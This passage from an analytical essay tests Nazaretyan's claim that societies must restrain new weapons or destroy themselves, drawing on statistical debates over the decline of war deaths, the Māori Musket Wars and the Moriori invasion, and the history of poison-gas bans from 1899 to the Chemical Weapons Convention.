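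Even allowing for this criticism, many small societies were plainly more dangerous than a modern state at peace. But this does not confirm Nazaretyan's law. Pinker attributes the decline in violence to states, trade and wider sympathies, which could have reduced it without badly restrained societies destroying themselves.

### The effect of larger populations

The share of people killed in war could also fall because societies grow larger, even if they show no more restraint. A raid that kills five people in a village of 100 leaves a twentieth of the village dead. A country of 100 million would have to lose five million people to suffer the same proportion of deaths, and few enemies can kill that many.

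The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared the share of people killed in 24 human societies without states and in the countries that fought the two world wars, along with the share of chimpanzees killed in 11 communities, as Science News reported in *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* (2017). The share killed tended to fall as population rose. Pinker replied that for an average person life was still "far more dangerous" without a state. Science News also reported the objection that India lost almost none of its people in the Second World War because it was thousands of miles from the main fronts, regardless of its population, while the Soviet Union lost nearly 1 per cent a year.

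Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, used army sizes for 295 societies and deaths in 430 conflicts to estimate how war deaths rise with population. Army size rises with population to the power of 0.86, so a society with ten times as many people has about seven times as many fighters. Deaths rise with army size to the power of 1.18, so an army ten times as large suffers about fifteen times as many deaths. In a larger society, a smaller share of people fight, but those who do are more likely to die.

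Oka and colleagues conclude that population size explains the falling share of people killed in war better than growing peacefulness does. However, simply combining their two exponents implies that a population ten times larger has roughly ten times as many deaths, so the share barely changes. Their direct estimate from the world wars does imply a falling share, but its margin of error includes no fall. After allowing for scale, they also found no significant difference between small societies and modern states at war, though with only about 20 small-scale cases they could easily have missed one. The scaling studies weaken the case that a falling share shows growing restraint, but they don't show that population size explains the whole fall.

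Some critics think deaths should not be divided by population at all. Rozov (2023), in *Overcoming the Social-Evolutionary Paradox of Violence*, quotes the sociologist Siniša Malešević, who asks what population growth in Brazil or India has to do with the slaughter at Stalingrad. In Pinker's arithmetic, that growth offsets the deaths. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset argues more formally, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionately bloodier. Because the world's population has grown so fast for 200 years, dividing by it would make almost any steady series look like a decline.

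Both measures are legitimate. Deaths per head show how dangerous life was for a person picked at random. Absolute deaths are more useful for judging whether enormous wars have become less likely, which is the more important question for a theory about self-destruction.

### The lull since 1945

No war since 1945 has come close to the toll of the Second World War. By Pinker's figures, war killed almost 300 people per 100,000 a year at the height of that war, almost 30 during the Korean War, and fewer than 1 in the early twenty-first century. Statisticians disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real change or a run of luck.

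Trends in war deaths are hard to judge because a handful of wars account for most of the deaths. Clauset illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans kept their present average height but varied in height as much as wars vary in deaths, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people could pass thousands of tiny ones and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

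Clauset examined the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter by size. Large wars began about every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many histories, keeping the real starting dates but giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. In 62 per cent of them, a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939 occurred even though the odds that a war would be large stayed constant. If the same process continues, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

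The test could have missed a real change, because with so few large wars it can detect only a dramatic shift. Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last about 100 more years before it could be distinguished from chance. He also leaves out civil wars, which have been about three times as numerous.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied a much longer period, covering 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts with at least five million dead came 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one prove little. Ancient death tolls are often guesses, and the figure of 13 million for China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century could be ten times too high. Cirillo and Taleb therefore varied the estimates and deleted conflicts at random, and the distribution kept its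 general shape. They sometimes write as if they had refuted the long peace, but elsewhere they concede that the data favour neither side. The second position is sounder, because failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there was none.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similarly gloomy view in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted about two wars per century over five centuries that engulfed the whole international system, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of going 70 years without such a war is about 24 per cent (0.98 to the power of 70), and it falls below 5 per cent only after nearly 150 years. Braumoeller also found that extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than in the 1930s, though the chapter *Is War Less Deadly?* points out that this conclusion depends on war sizes following a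 power law.

Braumoeller also studied how often states start conflicts of any size, and found warlike and peaceful periods but no steady trend. Pinker objected, in an email exchange with National Geographic, that this method lumps trivial clashes with major wars. When the United States fired cruise missiles at Sudan in 1998, it ran far less risk of escalation than when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Pinker's objection is a fair criticism of the count of conflicts, but it doesn't affect the argument about the largest wars.

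Other statisticians do find a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used methods built for such lopsided data and detected breaks around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and in 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) is less decisive. With raw battle deaths, the estimated probability that wars had become less severe never rose above 0.37, but it was higher once the deaths were adjusted for population. Severe wars since 1946 were also only about half as common as expected from the earlier record. There may well have been an improvement after 1945, but eighty years is too short to establish it, and the answer depends on the choice of measure.

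The very low death rates of the early 2000s have not lasted. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the standard count, reported in June 2025 that 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. The Peace Research Institute Oslo estimated that there were about 129,000 battle deaths that year, most of them in Ukraine and Gaza. This is about 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide, roughly a twentieth of the rate during the Korean War. Heavy fighting continued in Ukraine and Sudan in 2025. These numbers are inconsistent with a smooth decline towards zero, but they are almost no help in estimating the chance of a third world war.

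### Why a falling average can hide a rising danger

Suppose violence in an imaginary world kills 50 people per 100,000 every year, and no weapon can push the toll much higher. Then somebody invents a weapon so terrible that most people stop fighting. The usual toll drops to 5 per 100,000, but each year now carries a 1 in 500 chance of a war that kills half of humanity.

Such a war would kill 50,000 people per 100,000. At odds of 1 in 500 a year, it adds an average of 100 deaths per 100,000 a year, so the expected toll has risen from 50 to 105. Yet there is about an 85 per cent chance (0.998 to the power of 80) that the first 80 years pass without the great war. In that case, a historian with perfect records would report that the new weapon had cut violent deaths by nine-tenths.

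Better records would not help the historian much, because 80 quiet years are only weak evidence that the weapon is safe. They would be certain with a completely safe weapon, but they are also 85 per cent likely with the dangerous one. If the great war did come, there might be no survivors to include its deaths in the average.

Cirillo and Taleb tried to estimate how far the recorded average understates the expected death toll of large conflicts. They scaled past death tolls to today's population and looked at conflicts with more than 145,000 adjusted deaths. The recorded average was about 18 million deaths, but it roughly doubled to 37 million when they allowed for wars larger than any yet fought, up to one that killed the entire human population. The higher figure depends heavily on the shape they assumed for the extreme end of the distribution, where there are no recorded cases. It is much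 more certain that the recorded average is too low, since a record without a worst case will usually understate the true average.

Nazaretyan claims that the more destructive a weapon is, the fewer people it kills. Rifles have killed far more people than nuclear bombs, but this comparison covers only what has happened so far, and near misses suggest that the yearly chance of nuclear war has been above zero.

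### Murder and war

The evidence for a decline is best for frequent, small-scale killings. The criminologist Manuel Eisner used court and coroners' records from Western Europe to show that murder rates fell from somewhere between 20 and 40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the mid-twentieth century. Medieval population figures are rough, but the fall is too large for that to explain it. Most of it also came before modern surgery, so better treatment of the wounded can't explain it either. Handguns became cheap and reliable over the same centuries, which makes this decline the best support for Nazaretyan's prediction. The political scientist Azar Gat told Science News that much of the earlier decline, when the first states formed, also came from fewer murders and blood feuds as rulers enforced the law.

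Rozov (2022), in *Humanism of Orders and Organized Violence*, agrees that control over individual violence grew with each stage of social development, helped in modern Europe by expanding police forces and growing self-restraint. But he denies that Nazaretyan has found a law, because a society threatened by a new weapon may develop better rules or may instead disarm, expel, enslave or exterminate its opponents, as societies often have. He attributes the moderate level of violence since the 1950s, relative to the size of the arsenals, to nuclear parity between the Soviet Union and the United States, and sees no guarantee that these conditions will last.

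The states that suppressed feuds and murder also built the armies that fought the world wars. According to Rozov, the scale of organised violence kept growing from about 1400 until the 1950s, even as ideas of equality and humane government spread. A government can reduce murder because it has courts and police with power over almost everyone in its territory. Nobody has comparable power over nuclear-armed states, so the long fall in murder gives little reason to think they won't fight each other.

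## Muskets in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century

Averages over centuries can't isolate the effect of one weapon, because laws, wealth and beliefs change along with it. A weapon that arrives from abroad comes closer to a natural experiment, in which circumstances change one factor and leave the others much the same. Europeans had centuries to get used to guns as they developed them, but a society that buys guns from visiting ships can acquire the same capability in a few years, while its customs are still suited to clubs and spears.

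Nazaretyan admits that cases of imported weapons look artificial, but argues that they speed events up enough to make causes and effects visible. When a society develops its own technology, the consequences of a gap between that technology and the institutions that restrain it may take centuries to appear.

### The carbine story

In his example from the Vietnam War, a "Paleolithic Mountain Khmer tribe" obtained American carbines and quickly mastered them. The hunters wiped out the local animals and then shot each other, and the survivors left the mountains and disappeared.

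Nazaretyan does not name the tribe, the place or the year. His only source is a 1994 Russian article by Pegov and Puzachenko, *Society and Nature on the Threshold of the 21st Century*, whose title doesn't suggest fieldwork. The Soviet ethnographer Chesnov used "Mountain Khmers" in 1966 for several highland peoples of southern Vietnam, including the Bahnar, Sedang and Mnong, rather than for a single tribe. These peoples grew rice on cleared hillsides and used iron tools, so they were not Palaeolithic. Observers could also reach the highlands. Olsen (2002), in *Citizen Anthropologist/Military Adviser*, discusses ethnographic fieldwork there during the war, in which he served as an American sergeant.

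The first half of the story is plausible. According to Mongabay's *War and conservation in Cambodia* (2009), World Wildlife Fund researchers who interviewed Cambodian villagers concluded that decades of conflict had pushed them into unsustainable hunting and caused widespread declines in wildlife. But evidence of overhunting does not show that tribes exterminated one another. From 1961 the United States armed tens of thousands of Vietnamese highlanders, many of them with carbines, and no well-documented case has emerged of a tribe wiping itself out. People who left the mountains in those years may also have been fleeing bombs or forced resettlement. Without a better source, the story is not evidence for the law.

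### Who had muskets, and what they cost

The Musket Wars, fought among Māori tribes mostly between 1818 and 1840, are much better documented. European traders began selling muskets in New Zealand early in the nineteenth century. The first tribe to acquire them in large numbers was Ngāpuhi, in the far north, where many foreign ships called at the Bay of Islands.

The first muskets were slow to reload and often failed, and a trained warrior with a long club could do more damage. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui, Ngāti Whātua fighters with traditional weapons ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi force that had a few muskets. Two brothers of Hongi Hika, later the most famous Ngāpuhi commander, died there.

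Muskets were also expensive. In 1820 one cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Basil Keane's *Musket wars*, an article in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia. Traders also took flax, which Māori workers scraped by hand into fibre for rope. Buyers then needed a steady supply of powder and lead, and somebody to repair the guns. According to the national museum, Te Papa, Ngāpuhi raiders took captives and made them produce goods to exchange for more muskets. Successful raids therefore helped to pay for later ones, which gave musket owners a reason to keep raiding.

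Keane divides the arming of a tribe into stages. At first the tribe had a few bad guns, which mainly frightened people. Then it had hundreds, which gave it an enormous advantage over any neighbour that had none. Finally it had as many as it needed, and its people could go back to ordinary work. Skill developed gradually because early owners had too little ammunition to practise, and controlled volleys came later. The jump in capability took one or two decades, slower than in the carbine story but still very fast for a change in custom.

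### Custom as restraint and as pressure

Māori had peaceful ways of settling disputes. NZHistory, the government's history website, lists diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts, escape and *taua muru*, in which an injured group stripped the offenders of their property. But *utu*, the obligation to restore balance after a gift or an injury, could also require a group to answer one killing with another. No ruler over the northern communities could forbid a war. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti / The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014), the report of an official inquiry into Māori claims against the Crown, describes these communities as fiercely independent but conscious of kinship, and able to cooperate or fight as circumstances demanded.

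Before muskets, many of the limits on killing were physical. Men fought hand to hand, usually in autumn after storing food for the winter, and many wars caused relatively few deaths. A duty to avenge the dead is bearable if a battle kills a dozen people, because a later battle can fulfil it, but if a raid kills several hundred, the survivors can fulfil that duty only by getting guns themselves.

One episode suggests that Māori commanders understood how deadly muskets were. In 1819 northern Ngāpuhi under Hongi fought southern Ngāpuhi under Te Morenga. Both sides had access to muskets but used traditional weapons, because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. They did not show the same restraint toward enemies who were not relatives.

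### The campaigns

From about 1818, Ngāpuhi war parties attacked tribes to the south that had few muskets or none. Hongi travelled to England with the missionary Thomas Kendall in 1820 and returned through Sydney in 1821 with several hundred more muskets. He attacked Ngāti Pāoa at Auckland that year, Ngāti Maru and the Waikato tribes in 1822, and Te Arawa on an island in Lake Rotorua in 1823. Panic caused many of the deaths. When Ngāpuhi fired on the Waikato fort at Mātakitaki, fleeing people crushed one another in its defensive ditch.

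Hongi is a poor example of the gap between firearms and "Stone Age psychology" that Nazaretyan uses to explain disasters of this kind. RNZ's public radio programme *The Musket Wars* describes him as a carver who was enthusiastic about new crops and tools, encouraged his people to read, and worked with Cambridge scholars on a Māori dictionary. He also had a rational reason to fight while his rivals still lacked muskets.

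Other tribes had just as good a reason to arm. Some Bay of Islands communities first bought muskets to defend themselves against Hongi's own people. Tribes further south then had to buy guns or risk death, slavery or exile, and many went on to attack weaker groups. Waikato fighters drove the Ngāti Toa chief Te Rauparaha from his harbour at Kāwhia in 1821. He moved south, helped conquer the Kāpiti coast, set up a trading station and then attacked the South Island. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* cites the historian Tom Brooking's argument that refugees met resistance wherever they went, which spread the fighting to places that had no part in the original quarrel. Fear explains the spread of the wars better than the intoxication with success that Nazaretyan expects of a society in this position, though Hongi's early campaigns may fit his description.

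### How many people died

The usual estimate is that the Musket Wars killed about 20,000 people in a population of perhaps 100,000, or one in five. The First World War killed about 18,000 New Zealanders from a population of more than a million, or less than 2 per cent.

Both numbers for the Musket Wars are uncertain. The first official census of Māori took place only in 1857–58, so historians have to rely on tribal traditions, the reports of missionaries and traders, and rough estimates of the earlier population. Keane gives 20,000 as a likely total for direct and indirect deaths, without explaining its basis, and acknowledges that the real number is unknown. Steve Watters's *Musket wars*, a feature on NZHistory, gives an estimate of 20,000 killed, but its overview mentions only "thousands". Some estimates reach 40,000. Even if hunger and disease caused half of the usual 20,000 deaths, the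 direct deaths would still amount to about a tenth of the population.

Applied to these wars, Nazaretyan's bloodshed ratio is nearly 10 per cent, more than twice the figure for Europe in the twentieth century. This is 20,000 deaths divided by the sum of the Māori populations in three years, roughly 100,000 in 1800, 60,000 in 1850 and 45,000 in 1900. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because introduced diseases were also shrinking the Māori population, which raises the ratio. Even so, these wars were probably among the deadliest of the period for the people involved.

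Estimates of the number of people enslaved or driven from their homes reach about 30,000 and are no more reliable. The effects on land are easier to trace. The fighting emptied whole regions, and the Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they had stood in 1840, which made many conquests legally permanent.

### Guns, potatoes or revenge

Historians disagree about what caused the warfare. The traditional explanation is that contact with Europeans was fatal, because Māori bought all the guns they could afford and killed as many rivals as they could. Hepburn-Roper (2022), in *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, a study of the musket trade, also holds that the new weapons led to a period of more intense warfare.

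James Belich suggested calling the Musket Wars the "Potato Wars". Māori men had to grow *kūmara*, the sweet potato, because its cultivation involved ritual. Potatoes had no such rules, so women and slaves could grow them while the men were away fighting. Potatoes also produced more food per hectare, and war parties could carry the surplus or sell it for muskets. *Musket Wars Wright and Ballara* (2009), a set of extracts from historians, dates the potato's arrival among Ngāpuhi to 1794 and describes the result as a logistical revolution. Captives grew potatoes, which freed more men to take more captives, and by the 1820s some war parties stayed away for as long as a year.

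Angela Ballara's *Taua* (2003) places the wars in a much longer history of Māori politics. In her view, old grievances would have led to these wars even without muskets, which only made them more destructive. Hongi's victory over Ngāti Whātua in 1825, for instance, avenged the defeat at Moremonui some 18 years earlier. New Zealand Wars' *The Earlier Musket Wars* quotes her description of warfare as "an integral part of the Māori political system", but adds that other historians doubt it was so constant.

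If muskets caused the wars, the case supports Nazaretyan almost directly, since capability rose suddenly among people whose customs had developed under weaker weapons. Belich's explanation also fits Nazaretyan's law, which covers production as well as weapons, but it means the case can't serve as a natural experiment on the effect of muskets. They arrived with potatoes, pigs, iron tools, ships and new diseases, so nobody can attribute the whole death toll to them. Belich's explanation also suggests that an observer who watched only for better weapons would have missed much of the danger.

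Ballara's reading may be the closest to the weak form of the thesis, although it looks like the most damaging to it. In her account, Māori pursued the same obligations as before with a deadlier weapon, and far more people died. Her account does undermine the idea that Māori society had been in balance before the musket upset it. *Utu* had always pressed people to fight as well as restrained them, and Nazaretyan's single term for cultural regulation can't represent a custom that does both.

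Revenge helps to explain whom a tribe attacked, and potatoes explain how it could attack people hundreds of kilometres away, but neither explains the timing very well. Potatoes had been growing in the north for over twenty years before the great campaigns began, *utu* was far older, and both remained when the wars died down. The distribution of muskets did change at roughly the right times, from very unequal in the early 1820s to fairly equal ten years later.

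### Why the fighting stopped

Exhaustion helped end the wars. Hongi's expedition to Rotorua in 1823 had 3,000 men, but his 1825 expedition had only 350, because Ngāpuhi also needed their warriors as farmers and fishermen. According to NZHistory's *End of the wars*, tribal economies could no longer sustain fighting on such a scale. But exhaustion usually passes, so it can't explain why a tribe would not start fighting again once it had recovered.

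Christianity is the best candidate for moral growth, but it had little influence on warring chiefs until the 1830s, although missionaries had settled in the Bay of Islands in 1814, several years before the worst campaigns. By the 1830s the chiefs were looking for a way to make peace without losing face, and missionaries could mediate. In 1845 a bishop and a British major persuaded a Ngāti Tūwharetoa war party to turn back, and its members fired their last shots into the air. New beliefs may well have helped such truces last, but they probably did not create the first ones, which Te Papa dates to around 1830 and calls "uneasy".

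New political arrangements came later still. Britain sent a Resident in 1833 but gave him no troops. In 1835, northern chiefs signed a declaration of independence that provided for a yearly congress to make laws, but northern alliances were at war again within two years. The Treaty of Waitangi, through which Britain claimed sovereignty, came in 1840, after most of the fighting was over. Unease about the traders who armed the tribes was one reason Britain annexed New Zealand. The colony did not restrict arms imports by law until December 1845, more than 25 years after the first major musket raids, and it did so because Māori were now fighting the Crown.

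The remaining explanation, equal armament, fits the timing best. Once all the tribes had muskets, according to NZHistory, "there were no more easy victories." Defenders had also redesigned the *pā*, or fortified settlement. A light outer fence slowed attackers within close range while defenders fired from a trench through an inner stockade. Later builders added angles that let defenders shoot along the walls, and hung bundles of green flax to deaden incoming fire. In 1832 Waikato drove off a Ngāpuhi invasion, and in the South Island Ngāi Tahu became much harder to attack after acquiring guns. Fully armed tribes also needed fewer captives to pay for weapons, which reduced one of the rewards for raiding.

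Attacks did not stop as soon as tribes were equally armed. Waikato forces kept attacking Taranaki until 1834, and a Waikato-based chief took a Te Arawa fort in 1836, when most tribes were heavily armed. But if fear of losses restrained people, attacks should have continued against those who could not shoot back, and one such attack took place in 1835.

In 1835, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, two Taranaki tribes driven south by earlier fighting, sailed to the Chatham Islands with muskets. The Moriori who lived there had outlawed killing centuries before, and their men settled quarrels by fighting with poles, stopping at first blood. Moriori leaders met and decided to keep their law and offer to share the islands. The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. Killing, slavery and disease cut the population from about 1,700 to roughly 100 by the early 1860s.

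The peace among the mainland tribes extended only to people with guns. If the tribes had come to think conquest wrong, the Moriori should have been safer in 1835 than in 1820, but they were invaded that year. This does not refute Nazaretyan's law, which concerns catastrophes that societies bring on themselves. But it fits poorly with the belief that restrained societies are more likely to survive, because few societies have shown more restraint in proportion to their weapons than the Moriori.

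The mainland is harder for his formula to explain. The spread of muskets raises technological power, which should make a society less stable, yet the wars subsided as the guns spread. He could count deterrence as a kind of cultural regulation, since chiefs did learn to hold back. But a chief who holds back because an attack would fail may not have changed his morals, and he has reason to attack again if he gets a better weapon or finds a weaker neighbour. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness. Nobody can tell how long the Māori truces would have lasted on their own, because within about ten years British rule had changed who was fighting whom.

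## Poison gas: banned in 1899, used in 1915

Governments agreed to ban poison gas in 1899, almost sixteen years before the first large attack and before anyone had built an effective gas shell. New Zealand's colonial government, by contrast, restricted arms imports only after Māori had been fighting with muskets for a generation. In Nazaretyan's account, societies learn restraint from disaster, so the gas ban lets us see what happens when the rule comes before the disaster.

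### What the 1899 ban covered

The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague, prohibited its parties from using "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases." The ban applied only between those parties, and it would lapse in any war that a state outside the agreement joined.

The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that choking soldiers was no crueller than torpedoing a ship and drowning its crew. He also thought that future weapons might be decisive without causing needless suffering, according to The Trench, a website on chemical disarmament. Britain had wanted unanimity and also stayed out at first. It joined on 30 August 1907, according to the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907).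 Germany had joined in 1900. By April 1915 every major power in the war was a party, so the ban applied. Under its own terms, it lapsed two years later when the United States, which was not a party, entered the war.

The wording left two loopholes in the 1899 ban. A shell that scattered steel fragments as well as gas did not have spreading gas as its "sole object", and a gas cylinder was not a projectile. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) recounts that German writers later used both arguments. The British government's 1907 translation had left out the word "sole". When a member of Parliament raised the question in May 1915, the junior war minister Harold Tennant conceded that the text covered only projectiles, but said that its purpose was obviously to stop the gas, however an army spread it (Hansard, 1915).

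Tennant had the better argument, and a separate Hague rule banned "poison or poisoned weapons" without mentioning projectiles. But the legal historian Miloš Vec, in a chapter of the same 2017 volume, found that pre-war lawyers explaining that rule wrote about poisoned wells and hardly ever about gas. Tighter drafting would have removed an excuse but probably would not have prevented the attack, because a 1902 German General Staff text held that a state at war could use any means its aim required, limited by custom but not by international law.

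### Why Germany used it

By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium were stuck in trenches, and neither side could break through with artillery and infantry. German companies made almost 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes, but the war had cut them off from most of their customers, leaving them with idle plants and skilled chemists. They already made large amounts of chlorine for civilian use. The chemist Fritz Haber would have preferred to fire the gas from guns, but Germany was short of shells. He proposed releasing it from cylinders for the wind to carry, which saved ammunition and avoided the word "projectiles" in the 1899 ban.

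Fear that the enemy would use gas first is the weakest of the usual explanations for the German attack at Ypres. French troops had some tear-gas grenades in 1914, and German officials later described the attack as a reprisal. Vec reports that modern historians reject the reprisal claim and that no surviving document records the real motive. Fear of enemy gas became a much stronger reason for using it after the first attack.

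Some German commanders expected retaliation. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would use gas too and that the prevailing westerly wind would favour them. But the Allied response was likely to be slow, since Britain produced about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany, and France had been importing its chlorine from Germany.

### Ypres and the gas war

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front and released about 150 tonnes of chlorine. Casualty estimates vary, but a common one is 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured. The defenders panicked and the line broke. The German command had doubted that the gas would work and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

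Britain replied at Loos five months later, in wind so poor that the gas injured more than 2,600 of its own soldiers in three days. But Rupprecht was right in the long run, as Britain launched about 150 of the war's 220 gas-cloud attacks. Phosgene, which is deadlier than chlorine, followed in December 1915. Mustard gas, which burns the skin and lingers on the ground, was introduced in July 1917. By the armistice, about half of Germany's artillery shells contained gas.

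Germany had suffered little diplomatically for breaking the rule. Vec found few formal protests from the Allied governments, which were acquiring gas of their own. The International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to all sides in February 1918 to stop using gas, and the Allies answered that they were using it in reprisal.

Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* estimates that gas killed 91,198 people and put another 1.2 million in hospital. The war killed between nine and ten million soldiers, so gas accounts for just under 1 per cent of military deaths, and for less if civilians are included. Even that may be too high, because some 56,000 of the gas deaths are Russian and historians dispute the Russian figures. Without Russia the share is about half of 1 per cent. Jones's *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* puts the total number of victims at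 only half a million.

Gas killed few people relative to the effort put into it, largely because of better masks. From July 1917 British casualty stations admitted about 161,000 gas cases, of whom 1,859 died, or little more than 1 per cent. The armies showed hardly any restraint by 1918, though a historian who looked only at the deaths could easily conclude that they had.

### The Geneva Protocol

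Governments tried again to ban poison gas after the war. A treaty negotiated in Washington in 1922 never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines. The Geneva Protocol followed on 17 June 1925 and came into force in 1928. It banned the use in war of poisonous gases "and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so the ban no longer depended on whether the gas was delivered by projectile. It also banned bacteriological weapons.

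In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) describes the Protocol as a contract that bound its parties only "as between themselves". If one side used gas, the other could use it in return. Many governments attached reservations stating this, and some extended it to violations by an enemy's allies. The Protocol did not protect colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined. The United States and Japan had not ratified it when the Second World War began, according to *Primary Documents*, an online archive of historical texts.

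The Protocol also let states develop, make and store as much gas as they liked, and NTI, a disarmament organisation, points out that it contains no provisions for verification. The Protocol omitted these controls because military advisers to the League of Nations had decided in 1920 that limiting production in peacetime would not prevent use in war. The French delegate René Viviani added that nobody could stop the use of gas without stopping its manufacture, and that gas production would be harder to stop than gun production because ordinary industry needed many of the same chemicals.

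States promised each other only that they would not use gas first, and they kept the means to retaliate. This arrangement can be fairly stable between two well-armed rivals, but it gives very little protection to a country without gas.

### Why armies did not use gas in Europe after 1939

The European powers entered the Second World War expecting gas attacks, and Britain issued masks to its whole population. Yet neither side used gas as a deliberate method of war on the main European battlefields. Historians have proposed four explanations.

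Unreadiness is most convincing as an explanation for the first year or two, when stocks were small. It can't explain the restraint in 1944. By then both sides had enormous stocks, and Germany's included about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun, against which Allied troops had no good protection.

The explanation that gas had little military use is more persuasive. Gas slows an army that wants to advance through the ground it has just contaminated, and Germany's attacks of 1939–41 depended on speed. The explanation is weaker for Germany's defense of Normandy in 1944, because a defender has less to lose from contaminated ground. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have made the Allies lose their foothold there.

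The norm against gas had some influence, but it is easy to exaggerate. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on any German force that landed, which would have been first use and a breach of the Protocol. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked for a cold-blooded study of gassing German cities, and the chiefs of staff advised against it on military grounds. The German government was murdering huge numbers of people in gas chambers in those years, so moral revulsion can hardly have kept it from using gas on the battlefield. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that the culture of the armies mattered more than the treaty, because officers who disliked gas had neglected to prepare for it. If so, the norm may have had an indirect effect by helping to make gas unattractive to professional soldiers.

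Fear of retaliation fits German behaviour best. Churchill publicly threatened in 1942 to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and by 1944 the Allied air forces could easily have carried out the threat. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. In fact they couldn't, and did not know that tabun existed, so Germany was deterred partly by a mistaken belief.

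### Enemies who could not reply

If fear of retaliation was the main restraint, governments should have been readier to use gas on people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and Ethiopia joined in 1935. From December 1935, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, many of them barefoot and almost none with masks. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion but left out oil, and Italy won the war.

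*Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* documents that Japan began making gas in secret in 1929 and used it extensively in China. Japan had not ratified the Protocol, but the UK government's list of parties to the 1899 Declaration includes both Japan and China, so Japan was still subject to legal limits.

Two Japanese orders come close to a controlled comparison, because the army, the weapon and the law were the same but the likely opponents differed. According to a history excerpted by Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to authorise gas for the army in southern China. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff explicitly prohibited its use. The historian infers that commanders feared retaliation by Western powers, though the order does not prove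 that motive.

The table adds the war between Iraq and Iran, in which Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents.

| | Rule between the two sides | Could the victims reply in kind? | Gas on the battlefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 1915 | Hague Declaration | Not for five months | Yes |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Geneva Protocol | No | Yes |
| China, 1937–45 | Hague Declaration | No | Yes |
| Main European fronts, 1939–45 | Geneva Protocol | Yes, at once | No |
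| Iran and Iraq, 1983–88 | Geneva Protocol | Hardly | Yes |

All five cases had a written rule, so the rule can't explain why they differed. Counting treaties would suggest that Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany in 1944 had much the same protection. Restraint also depends on whether anyone can detect a violation and punish it, and for most of this period only a victim with its own gas could do that. The peace that followed the Musket Wars had the same limit and did not protect the Moriori, who had no muskets.

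These wars were chosen because gas was an issue in them, though. Most wars since 1945 have involved at least one side that could not have retaliated with gas, yet most were fought without it. The United States did not use lethal gas in Korea, although it was not yet a party to the Protocol. Some of this restraint must come from the norm, or from a belief that gas isn't worth the trouble.

### Declarations and inspectors

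The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so one party's violation no longer releases the others. They also agree not to develop, make or keep such weapons. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds an amount suited to that use. The Convention therefore allows chlorine for treating water but bans it in bombs.

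The Chemical Weapons Convention's larger change was in verification. Each state must declare its weapons and the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague with no counterpart under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, checks the declarations, monitors the destruction and regularly visits civilian chemical plants. A party can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, but no state used that power in the Convention's first 25 years.

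Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. This reduced countries' capability to use chemical weapons, which neither earlier agreement had attempted. If Ypres is the first demonstration of the danger and the Convention is the first binding rule with an enforcement system, the lag was 82 years. The 1899 Declaration does not shorten that lag, because nobody enforced it.

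### What the inspectors missed in Syria

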